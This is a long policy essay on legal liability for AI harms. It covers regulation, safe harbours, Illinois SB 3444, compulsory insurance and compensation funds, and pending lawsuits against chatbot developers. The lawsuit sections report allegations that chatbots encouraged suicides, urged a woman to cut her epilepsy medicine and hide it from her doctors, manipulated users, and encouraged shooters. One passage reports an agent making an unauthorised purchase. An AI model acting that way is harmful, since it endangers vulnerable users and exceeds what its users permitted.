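The case for regulation assumes an agency with enough expertise, money and independence to do the job. Ramakrishnan acknowledges the dangers of industry capture and limited competence. An agency would have to recruit from the companies it supervises or rely on them to explain their own models. Funding would also be a problem. Sharkey quotes the Supreme Court's observation that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs. Outside evaluators could supply the expertise, but they would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them.

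A weak regulator could even leave victims worse off. If it approved the $10 million safety programme, the developer could present that approval to a jury as evidence of reasonable care. California and New York have started by requiring frontier developers to publish their safety protocols, which lets juries compare those protocols with what a company actually did.

Ramakrishnan would keep lawsuits as a backstop against these dangers. Shavell also favoured combining regulation with liability, and warned that companies would do no more than the rules required if compliance always protected them from liability. Sharkey proposes a similar combination for AI, modelled on the system for drugs, with close review before release and lawsuits afterwards. She sees product liability as a way to gather information until regulations are in place. An agency that could order tests would also weaken developers'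 incentive to stay ignorant, because they could no longer avoid creating evidence by not testing.

Negligence law is a much better backstop for regulation when the developer can afford to compensate the victims. If the agency fails to notice that a chatbot encourages self-harm, the families can sue a developer that can afford to pay them. If it misses the fault behind a $10 trillion disaster, the victims can collect only a small part of their losses, and nothing if a jury decides that the developer took reasonable care. They probably couldn't recover the rest from the agency, because federal law generally protects the government from lawsuits over its regulatory judgments.

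## The case for limiting developers' liability

Some writers think that holding developers liable for harm, even only when they are careless, would do the public more harm than good. They argue that strict liability could drive a useful medical chatbot off the market, and that the threat of negligence suits can have the same effect because a company pays its lawyers even when it wins. People who lose a product this way, or never get it, seldom find out, and they have nobody to sue.

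### Ball's argument from history

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, makes the historical case in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. For most of American history, buyers and sellers settled by contract who would bear the cost if something went wrong. This worked badly once the seller was a large corporation and the buyer had to take its terms or leave them. In the mid-twentieth century a few judges and scholars, including Guido Calabresi, began to make manufacturers pay for defective products whether or not they had been careless, and even when a contract ruled out such liability. They expected that companies would compete on safety and that insurance would spread the cost.

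Ball considers the change a failure. Lawyers pursued the richest plausible defendant instead of the one most to blame. Malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, and day-care centres and towns struggled to buy insurance at all. Many vaccine makers left the American market. Most injured people still won nothing, while a few won fortunes. Ball's main example is a school groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, which appeals cut to $21 million, although the Environmental Protection Agency rates the weedkiller an unlikely carcinogen. (The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed its main ingredient as a probable one.)

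Ball argues that advocates of AI liability are making the same promises, but his history supports only part of his conclusion. He concedes that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved, so he has evidence of the lawsuits' costs but not of the injuries they prevented. He also had to correct the essay because, since 1998, the leading guidance for judges has treated design defects much like negligence. Many claims over a model's behaviour would allege a bad design, so strict liability, the rule he blames most, would often not apply.

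### Contracts in place of lawsuits

Software companies have mostly avoided liability by selling their products "as is" under contracts that disclaim it. Ball expects courts to stop accepting this for AI. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he proposes that developers and their business customers agree in advance who pays for what, with AI systems negotiating the terms. A florist using a model to take orders might get a more generous promise of cover than a hospital, where more can go wrong. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic facts about how they trained and tested each model. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims.

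Ball's scheme could serve the machinist with the insulin overdose better than a lawsuit. If the developer had promised the home-care company $1 million of coverage per patient, he could collect without proving that anyone was careless. But if the contract left patients out, he could sue only the home-care company, which might have $150,000 in the bank.

Ball says contracts could provide for injured third parties, but a developer and a customer have little reason to be generous to someone outside the contract. A reader commenting on the essay raised a similar objection, writing that the hard question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. Leaving the loss with the stranger is also a policy choice, and it burdens the person who could have done least to prevent the injury. Minimum contract terms could address this, but they would then amount to compulsory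 insurance for strangers.

Ball also concedes that his scheme does not suit catastrophes, such as a pandemic that starts in a company's AI-assisted research. He doubts that lawsuits would work for them either, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. He suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards, for these cases.

Ball's draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, contains no immunity for developers. It would require developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish their safety frameworks, and it would bar states from imposing certain new rules on developers for three years. Ordinary lawsuits would continue, and courts would consider who had "material control", meaning both the ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation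 that caused the harm. That might favour a developer when a customer had set up the system badly, but it would not give the developer a defence.

### Why suppliers abandoned medical implants

The best evidence that lawsuits can deprive people of useful products comes from medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, which contained a polymer from DuPont. The joints began to break up inside patients, and in 1990 Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material per implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

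Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. DuPont and several others stopped selling materials for permanent implants, including heart valves and pacemakers that nobody had complained about. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, a 2019 draft of a paper Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo published in 2022, measures what followed by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It leaves out jaw and breast implants because the failure of those products could distort the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had easier access to other suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of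 materials, more than a loss of demand, caused the decline. Patents for polymers did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

Like DuPont, a developer sells one general-purpose input to thousands of businesses. Suppose the home-care company pays $5,000 a year to use the model. DuPont's lawsuits cost it about $61,000 each on average, so defending one similar suit would use up twelve years of the company's fees, even if the developer won. The developer might reasonably refuse to sell to home-care companies at all. Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI, because its harms are hard to predict and many businesses that build on it are start-ups that would go bankrupt if sued.

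The comparison is weaker because an AI developer has more control over its product than DuPont had. Vitek decided how to use DuPont's polymer, but a developer trains the model that proposes the insulin dose, often runs it on its own servers and can change it after the sale. A rule like the 1998 exemption might not cover such a developer. Developers also depend on selling access to their models, so they are more likely to withdraw from risky uses than from the whole market.

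Other research suggests that implants were an unusually bad case. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, which found that greater liability was associated with more research or patenting on average, partly because companies looked for safer designs. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, covers 37 mass litigations over medical devices. It found that the companies being sued launched about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories while the lawsuits lasted, typically seven years. Competitors in those categories slowed down less. Launches recovered afterwards, and patenting never slowed. The damage seems to be worst when a supplier earns almost nothing from the risky customers and can easily do without them.

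The patent figures also do not show whether patients were worse off overall. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the injuries that some of those implants would have caused. Because Vitek went bankrupt and DuPont won at trial, patients and their health insurers bore much of the cost of the failed jaw joints.

### What plane owners did when they could no longer sue

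Another argument for limits is that people take less care when somebody else will pay for their injuries, which economists call moral hazard. Congress created a rare test of this in 1994, when it ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Until then, American manufacturers could face a lawsuit over any plane they had ever built, including one from the 1930s. Sales fell by about 90 percent in the early 1980s, which Marginal Revolution's *Why Don't We Have Flying Cars?* (2024) attributes partly to lawsuits and partly to federal regulation.

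Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008) used registration and accident records from 1982 to 2003 to compare planes older and younger than 18 years, before and after the law. The yearly chance of an accident was about 0.74%, and losing the right to sue reduced it by about 11%, with a similar drop for planes that turned 18 in later years. A later version of the study, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), put the overall reduction at 13.6%. Owners and pilots were already risking their lives, yet they took more care once they could not sue. Owners retired old planes sooner and flew them far less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

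The researchers could isolate the owners' behaviour because the manufacturers had designed the planes 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether manufacturers would design less safe planes if they were never liable. The 1994 law left them liable for a plane's first 18 years, when most of the evidence about a bad design would probably emerge. Giving an AI developer immunity from the day of release would be a much larger change. The closer parallel is a time limit on liability for models that people can download and keep using for years, like the five-year limit in the Future of Life Institute's bill.

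Moral hazard is a concern with deployers. If the developer covered every overdose, the home-care company might not bother to have a nurse check the doses. But people who catch an engineered virus, or lose power because an AI agent attacked the grid, never used the model, so they could not have used it more carefully. The implant study also fits these victims poorly. Implant patients wanted the product, so a lawsuit could hurt them, while a stranger may gain if a developer withdraws a dangerous model. A developer's customers have little reason to pay extra for a stranger's safety, so without liability or regulation the developer has little financial reason to provide it.

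Limiting the manufacturer's liability also left crash victims with fewer people to collect from. Kreindler, a law firm that represents them, points out in *General Aviation Safety Problems* that federal law does not require private pilots or mechanics to carry liability insurance, and that many cannot pay a judgment. The firm has an interest in more lawsuits, but the machinist would face the same problem with an uninsured deployer.

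### Safe harbours and Illinois SB 3444

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, and how much safety the public gets in return depends on how demanding those conditions are. Ball has suggested two forms as compromises. In one, developers would accept a regulator like the FDA in exchange for immunity or a firm cap on damages. In the other, a company that followed industry best practices would be protected from lawsuits, but a company could instead use its own methods and rely on insurance.

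Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have set easier conditions. It defines a *critical harm* as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

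Under the bill, a qualifying developer would be liable for such a harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its test results. The protocol would have to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and precautions, but the bill set no standard for how good they had to be. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to test its models.

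The bill did not require anyone else to pay in the developer's place. If a terrorist used a model to make a virus that injured 200 people, the victims could not sue a developer that had merely been careless. They could sue the terrorist, who would probably have no money, so their health insurers, Medicaid and their families would bear most of the cost. If the same virus injured 90 people, they could still sue the developer for negligence. The machinist could too, because his injury was far too small for the bill's limit on liability to apply.

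The strongest defence of this arrangement is that victims of the largest disasters could collect only a few cents on the dollar anyway, so they might lose little by trading their claims for better safety. But a developer worth $500 billion could easily pay for a $1 billion disaster, which is 0.2% of its value.

SB 3444 could also have weakened safety. Negligence law can give the developer in Ramakrishnan's example a reason to choose the $50 million safety programme over the $10 million one. Under the bill, the developer could publish the cheaper programme, follow it, and save $40 million, unless a court found that reckless.

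OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) said the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on serious harm without keeping the technology from people and businesses. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer also warned against a patchwork of state rules, and the bill would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Differing state laws do burden companies, especially small ones without compliance departments, as AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues. But states could agree on common safety rules without giving up victims' claims. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a weak approach to catastrophe and unlikely to pass.

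OpenAI has since changed its stated position. In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said the company had backed the bill to promote consistent safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbour for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the April statement, which praised the bill's approach and expressed no reservations about its central provision.

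The Senate moved the committee deadline for SB 3444 three times and on 22 May sent the bill back to the Assignments committee, where bills wait for a hearing (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, still listed that as the last action. OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which the legislature passed. It requires annual outside audits of large developers but, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, does not let victims sue under it.

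## The case for compulsory insurance and compensation funds

SB 3444 would have shielded developers from the largest claims without requiring anybody else to pay them. Some writers start instead with how victims would be paid. If a disaster could cost more than any company owns, or if victims cannot trace an injury to its source, a long dispute over fault may leave them unpaid. Lawmakers could require an industry to raise or pledge the money in advance and pay victims without a trial over who was careless. States did this for workplace injuries a century ago, and Congress passed similar laws for nuclear reactors in 1957 and childhood vaccines in 1986.

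### Who pays after a reactor accident

In the 1950s electricity companies mostly refused to build reactors because they could not buy affordable insurance against an accident that might bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability and required them to guarantee a sum for victims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the arrangement as of July 2025.

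The first $500 million comes from private insurance that the owner must buy for each reactor site. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells it at an average of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. According to the pool, the $500 million is a lifetime limit, so one accident reduces what is left for the next.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess. They owe the same amount for each reactor, however well they run their own plants (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total for the 95 reactors in the scheme. Owners pay in annual instalments after an accident, not in advance. If a court finds that claims may exceed the $500 million and the $15 billion combined, each owner owes a further 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.

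The industry's liability is capped at a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has committed only to decide whether victims need more help. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the owner's insurer would pay $500 million and reactor owners across the country would pay about $15.8 billion. Victims would bear most of the remaining $84 billion unless Congress voted to help them. They could not claim on their home insurance, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

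The biggest test so far came in 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, the insurers had money ready for evacuees' living expenses. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over economic losses. By contrast, businesses near the California gas leak recovered nothing for their lost trade.

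The last lawsuit over the Three Mile Island accident ended in 2003. Insurers had paid about $71 million, including legal costs, out of the $140 million then available from the site's own insurance, so the other reactor owners paid nothing. ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents* adds that insurers paid the plant's operator $300 million for damage to its own property. The accident is good evidence that the scheme pays modest claims quickly, but nobody has yet had to collect the pooled $15 billion.

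### A tax on every dose of vaccine

Vaccines seriously injure a very small number of people, even when the maker has done nothing wrong. In the early 1980s many parents came to believe that the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough had damaged their children's brains. According to a later Supreme Court opinion, the vaccine's makers faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

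Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Vaccine makers pay a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella shot is $2.25. The money goes into a compensation fund. Makers can add the tax to the price, passing it on to health insurers, government programmes and families.

An injured person generally has to claim from the fund before suing the maker. The government publishes a table of recognised injuries for each vaccine and how soon symptoms must start. If a child goes into anaphylactic shock within four hours of a tetanus shot, the family does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, and the fund pays unless the government proves another cause. If an injury is not in the table, the family must prove with medical evidence that the vaccine caused it. The fund covers medical care and lost earnings,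 pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and usually pays the family's lawyer separately. Under similar rules, the machinist with the insulin overdose would keep the third of his award that would otherwise go to his lawyer. The programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025).

A family's claim can depend on which injuries the table lists. Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old when she began having seizures after a whooping cough vaccination in 1992. The government removed her seizure disorder from the table a month before her parents filed their claim. They therefore had to prove that the vaccine caused it, could not, and lost. They then sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, arguing that it could have sold a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the 1986 Act bars all claims that a vaccine's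 design was defective, though people can still sue over manufacturing mistakes and some failures to warn.

Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would now make vaccine manufacturers adopt safer designs. The majority left that job to federal health agencies, which license vaccines and monitor them after release. No agency does this for frontier models, so a similar bar on lawsuits would reduce the pressure to adopt safer designs more for an AI developer than the vaccine bar did for Wyeth.

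### When insurers make companies safer

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, has done the most to adapt the nuclear scheme. His *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making frontier developers liable without proof of fault for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could claim only against the developer, up to a cap, and every frontier developer would have to buy insurance. If victims could also sue the cloud provider and the deployer, insurers might have to set money aside several times over for the same disaster.

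Trout wants compulsory insurance partly because the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. A yearly premium is harder for such a company to ignore than a court judgment that may never come. He also expects insurers to demand safer behaviour, as nuclear insurers do. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

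But insurance can also make a company more careless, unless the insurer's demands outweigh that effect. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that insurers work hardest to prevent harm when a few large policies expose them to a ruinous loss. They do less about small, frequent accidents, where inspecting each customer can cost more than it saves. In the studies of pollution insurance he cites, cover for minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced the harm.

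Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Reactor owners formed one to cover their plants, and its members must join an industry body that runs inspections. That body once got a utility's chief executive removed by taking warnings that managers had ignored to the company's board and the NRC. This supports Friedman's prediction that developers who shared one another's losses would watch one another. But federal inspectors also supervise reactors, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety is due to its insurers.

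For AI, Trout would require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier and only for catastrophes. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover, including for biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies exclude. A developer could not insure itself through a subsidiary, because the subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent's decisions. Insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered each year, or $120 million to $200 million for a $2 billion policy. He doubts they would offer much more than $500 million on their own, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they refuse, to force insurers into a pool.

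A $2 billion policy would cover 0.02% of the hypothetical $10 trillion disaster, so its main value would be in prevention. Trout estimates that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover. For losses beyond what private insurers can carry, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government provide the cover and charge developers a fee for each large training run.

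Price-Anderson once included such fees, but the government based them on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could not reduce the fee by running the plant more safely. Trout would base the AI fee on a regular survey of experts and developers. Respondents would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, a rule that in theory rewards honesty. Developers would still gain by understating the danger, so he suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee.

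His sample question is how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a disaster. If the fee depended only on the answer, careful and careless developers whose models used the same amount of computing power would pay the same, as the reactor owners did.

### The value of a cap

A cap on liability is a subsidy, because the public bears the expected losses above it without charging for them. In the $100 billion reactor accident, $84 billion lies above the cap. If the chance of that accident were 1 in 100,000 a year, the cap would be worth $840,000 a year to the owner, not far below the owner's $1.1 million premium, but it would be worth only $84,000 if the chance were 1 in a million. The subsidy never appears in a budget because no one pays it out, and its size depends on a probability that experts dispute.

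Trout replies that a company's liability is already limited by what it owns. If the liability cap is well above that amount and insurance is compulsory, victims can collect more than they would from a bankrupt company. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly make them reduce their activity.

This answer works well for a developer with $5 billion, but less well for the largest companies. According to Trout's 2025 paper, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For the hypothetical developer worth $500 billion, a $200 billion cap would protect $300 billion that victims of a larger disaster could otherwise claim. To meet Trout's condition, the cap would have to rise with the company's value.

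Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the public carries this risk whether or not there is a cap, because governments cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster. A promise made in advance at least lets the government demand premiums and security measures in return. They note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, although that is easy when no accident has come near the cap.

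In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether the public should underwrite private technological risk where the public benefit is unclear. Taxpayers have a reason to keep vaccine makers in business, because people who get vaccinated also protect their neighbours. It is harder to justify the same support for a company whose chatbot sells advertising.

The nuclear comparison has limits too. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are under central control and have physical limits that AI lacks. Kierans and colleagues reply that their comparison is with civilian power stations. But a power station stays on a licensed site where an insurer can inspect it, whereas a developer cannot recall or monitor a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

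### A fund for AI injuries

Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers a no-fault fund for harm done by AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. In one example, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, a loss too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A fund could simply check that the loss occurred and belonged to a listed category, such as unauthorised payments or disruption to a business.

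The list is easiest to write for harms that leave a record. The machinist could show the dose the assistant proposed and the hospital's diagnosis. A stolen bank login or a suicide may leave no such record. Vaccine officials can compare how often an illness follows a shot with how often it occurs without one. Without similar figures for chatbots, a fund would either turn away many of the victims who fail in court or pay for suicides and thefts that had nothing to do with AI.

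Missing data also makes it hard to set the levy. Suppose 200 million people use chatbots and 100 of them a year suffer injuries costing $1 million each. An annual levy of 50 cents per user would cover those costs. If 2,000 people a year are injured instead, the levy has to be $10, and a fund that collected 50 cents would run out of money in less than three weeks.

Private insurers have the same problem. They prefer to start with limited cover for a new risk and expand it as claims come in, but Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for old claims to predict new ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies the traditional tests of insurability, including whether losses are random and limited in size. Losses from a terrorist's use of a model are not random. Trout and colleagues add that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one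 fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

AI insurers would use tests of each system's performance in place of a claims history. Nuclear insurers also had very few accidents to learn from. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer. But premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed. Trout also concedes that insurers failed to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the pandemic.

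Haykel suggests a federal programme for reporting AI incidents and, to start with, small trial compensation funds, perhaps for agents that handle money. He warns that if joining were voluntary, the safest developers would leave to avoid paying for the others. But under a compulsory flat levy, a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one. Trout thinks such funds encourage more carelessness than any other form of insurance and make sense only alongside strict regulation. His example is the federal oil spill fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. Haykel points out that this fund can pay victims first and then recover the money from the company responsible, which restores some of the incentive to be careful.

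Price-Anderson's pooled payment does not require a forecast of losses, because reactor owners pay only after an accident. Frontier developers could also agree to pay after a disaster, but there are far fewer of them. Five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to match the reactor owners' $15 billion. A disaster that frightened customers and investors away from AI could also reduce the value of all five when the payments came due.

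## What courts have decided about AI developers so far

No fund of this kind exists for AI, so people who want a developer to pay have to sue. Dozens of private plaintiffs and nine American states have sued. Developers usually argue that existing law does not apply to them, and few judges have ruled on that argument. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a court ordering a developer to pay for an injury its model had caused.

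Most news about these cases reports allegations, which are one side's account. The first test is usually a motion to dismiss, in which the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy. A plaintiff who gets past that stage can demand the company's documents and go to a jury, but has not yet proved anything. Many cases then settle. A settlement sets no precedent and seldom includes an admission of fault.

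### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. Sen's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* reports that she blamed his death partly on his close emotional bond with the chatbot.

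In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product only for complaints about its design. Garcia could argue that the company should have checked users' ages or made the characters less convincing as people, but she could not use product liability against the ideas a character expressed.

Courts had made a similar distinction for books. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two mushroom enthusiasts who had relied on a published guide and then needed liver transplants. The judges held that product liability covered the physical book but not the information in it. They treated aeronautical charts differently because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to work as intended might also be an exception.

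The machinist with the insulin overdose would also lose his product liability claim if a judge saw the wrong dose as bad information, so his lawyer would point to the missing check on large doses. The mushroom enthusiasts lost their negligence claim too, because the court found that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. A developer has a weaker defense than that publisher, since no separate author wrote the model's answer.

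Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protects its characters' conversations. Courts had relied partly on free speech when they rejected suits by parents who blamed a song or a role-playing game for a child's suicide. Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that they were. The company could have raised the defence again later in the case.

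Conway's decision about Google may matter more to frontier developers, because Google did not run the app. Garcia alleged that Google had helped to build its models into Character.AI. A component supplier usually isn't liable for the finished product unless the component is defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it. She found that Garcia had alleged enough for the claim to go ahead. A developer that adapted its model for the home-care company could face a similar claim, while one that only sold access would have a better defence.

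In January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on confidential terms. Conway's ruling is one trial judge's view on a preliminary motion, and no other judge has to follow it.

### The injury suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence and defective design, among other claims. They allege that ChatGPT in effect endorsed his suicidal thoughts and failed to respond properly as the conversations moved towards self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that Adam broke its terms of use and bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

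A manufacturer usually can't use misuse as a defense if it should have foreseen that misuse. The parents' best evidence would therefore be records showing that OpenAI knew how easily teenagers got round the safeguards. A company that never studied the question would have fewer such records, and Ramakrishnan worries that this gives companies an incentive to stay ignorant. Sen's November 2026 survey of chatbot suits mentions no verdict or settlement in the case.

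Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce the medicine that controlled her epilepsy, hide the plan from her doctors and dismiss potentially serious symptoms. They also allege that it effectively practised medicine without a licence by designing the schedule for reducing her dose (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If a judge accepts that a licensing law can apply to software, a breach of that law could help them prove negligence.

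OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. That reply could work against the company. California doesn't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove negligence, but it has allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases since a 1974 decision about a car's gearbox. If ChatGPT is a product, the parents might be able to show the jury that OpenAI has since made a safer one.

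They would still have to prove that the reduced dose caused her death and that ChatGPT's advice led her to reduce it. The conversations may be unusually good evidence on the second point. Jurors could also decide that Wan was partly responsible, and California reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault. If they valued the loss at $5 million and put 40% of the blame on her, OpenAI would owe $3 million. No ruling in the case was known as of early December.

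Other plaintiffs make similar claims. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking medical help before he suffered a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. IT-Online describes three further suits in San Francisco, one over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib and two by adults who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. The claims include negligence, product liability, wrongful death and deliberately aiding a suicide. Plaintiffs may find it harder to win damages under negligence law for psychosis without physical injury.

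### Victims who never used the model

The suits over mass shootings test whether OpenAI's duty extends to victims who never used ChatGPT. Survivors and victims' families have sued the company over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked a federal court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

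A similar dispute over a mass shooting in Canada has reached a federal court in California. In 1976 California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI told the federal court that this standard should not apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

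The therapist comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows the patient and hears the threat in person, while a developer has hundreds of millions of users and may never have a human read the conversation. But a developer can search conversations automatically, and courts could apply a narrower duty once its staff have seen a credible threat. Whether developers owe a duty to strangers will also matter for harms other than shootings. Someone who caught an engineered virus would be a stranger to the developer too, and without such a duty, negligence law would not help them even if the developer had been careless.

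### Why Section 230 fits generated text poorly

Internet companies have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The protection applies against states as well as private plaintiffs, and it can end a case before the company has to hand over documents. A developer without it may have to pay for years of litigation even if it wins, as DuPont did over the jaw implants.

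If a member of an online diabetes forum recommends ten times the usual dose of insulin and a reader follows the advice, the reader can sue the member but not the forum. If an AI model gives the same advice, no other person wrote it. Section 230 protects a company only for information from another "information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. A developer that trained the model and runs it is at least partly responsible for its answers, so it is hard to see how they came from another provider.

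Developers can argue that a model draws on text other people wrote and responds to what the user typed. But the words "in part" make that argument difficult, and courts have denied protection to websites that materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The argument is stronger when a model accurately quotes a web page, because it then works much like a search engine. Character.AI falls in between, since its users write the descriptions of many characters and the model writes the dialogue.

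Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Conway's decision does not settle the issue, because Character Technologies based its motion on free speech instead. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own promises, so it would give OpenAI little protection against the states that accuse it of misleading the public about safety.

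### What the states want

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including deceptive and unfair business practices, negligence, strict product liability, fraud and public nuisance. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe for families. The state wants damages, civil penalties and court orders changing how the company operates.

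The consumer protection counts avoid many of the problems that private plaintiffs face. Florida's statute covers the sale of "any good or service", so a judge can apply it without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. To win on deception, the state must show that OpenAI made claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It can ask for penalties on that basis without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

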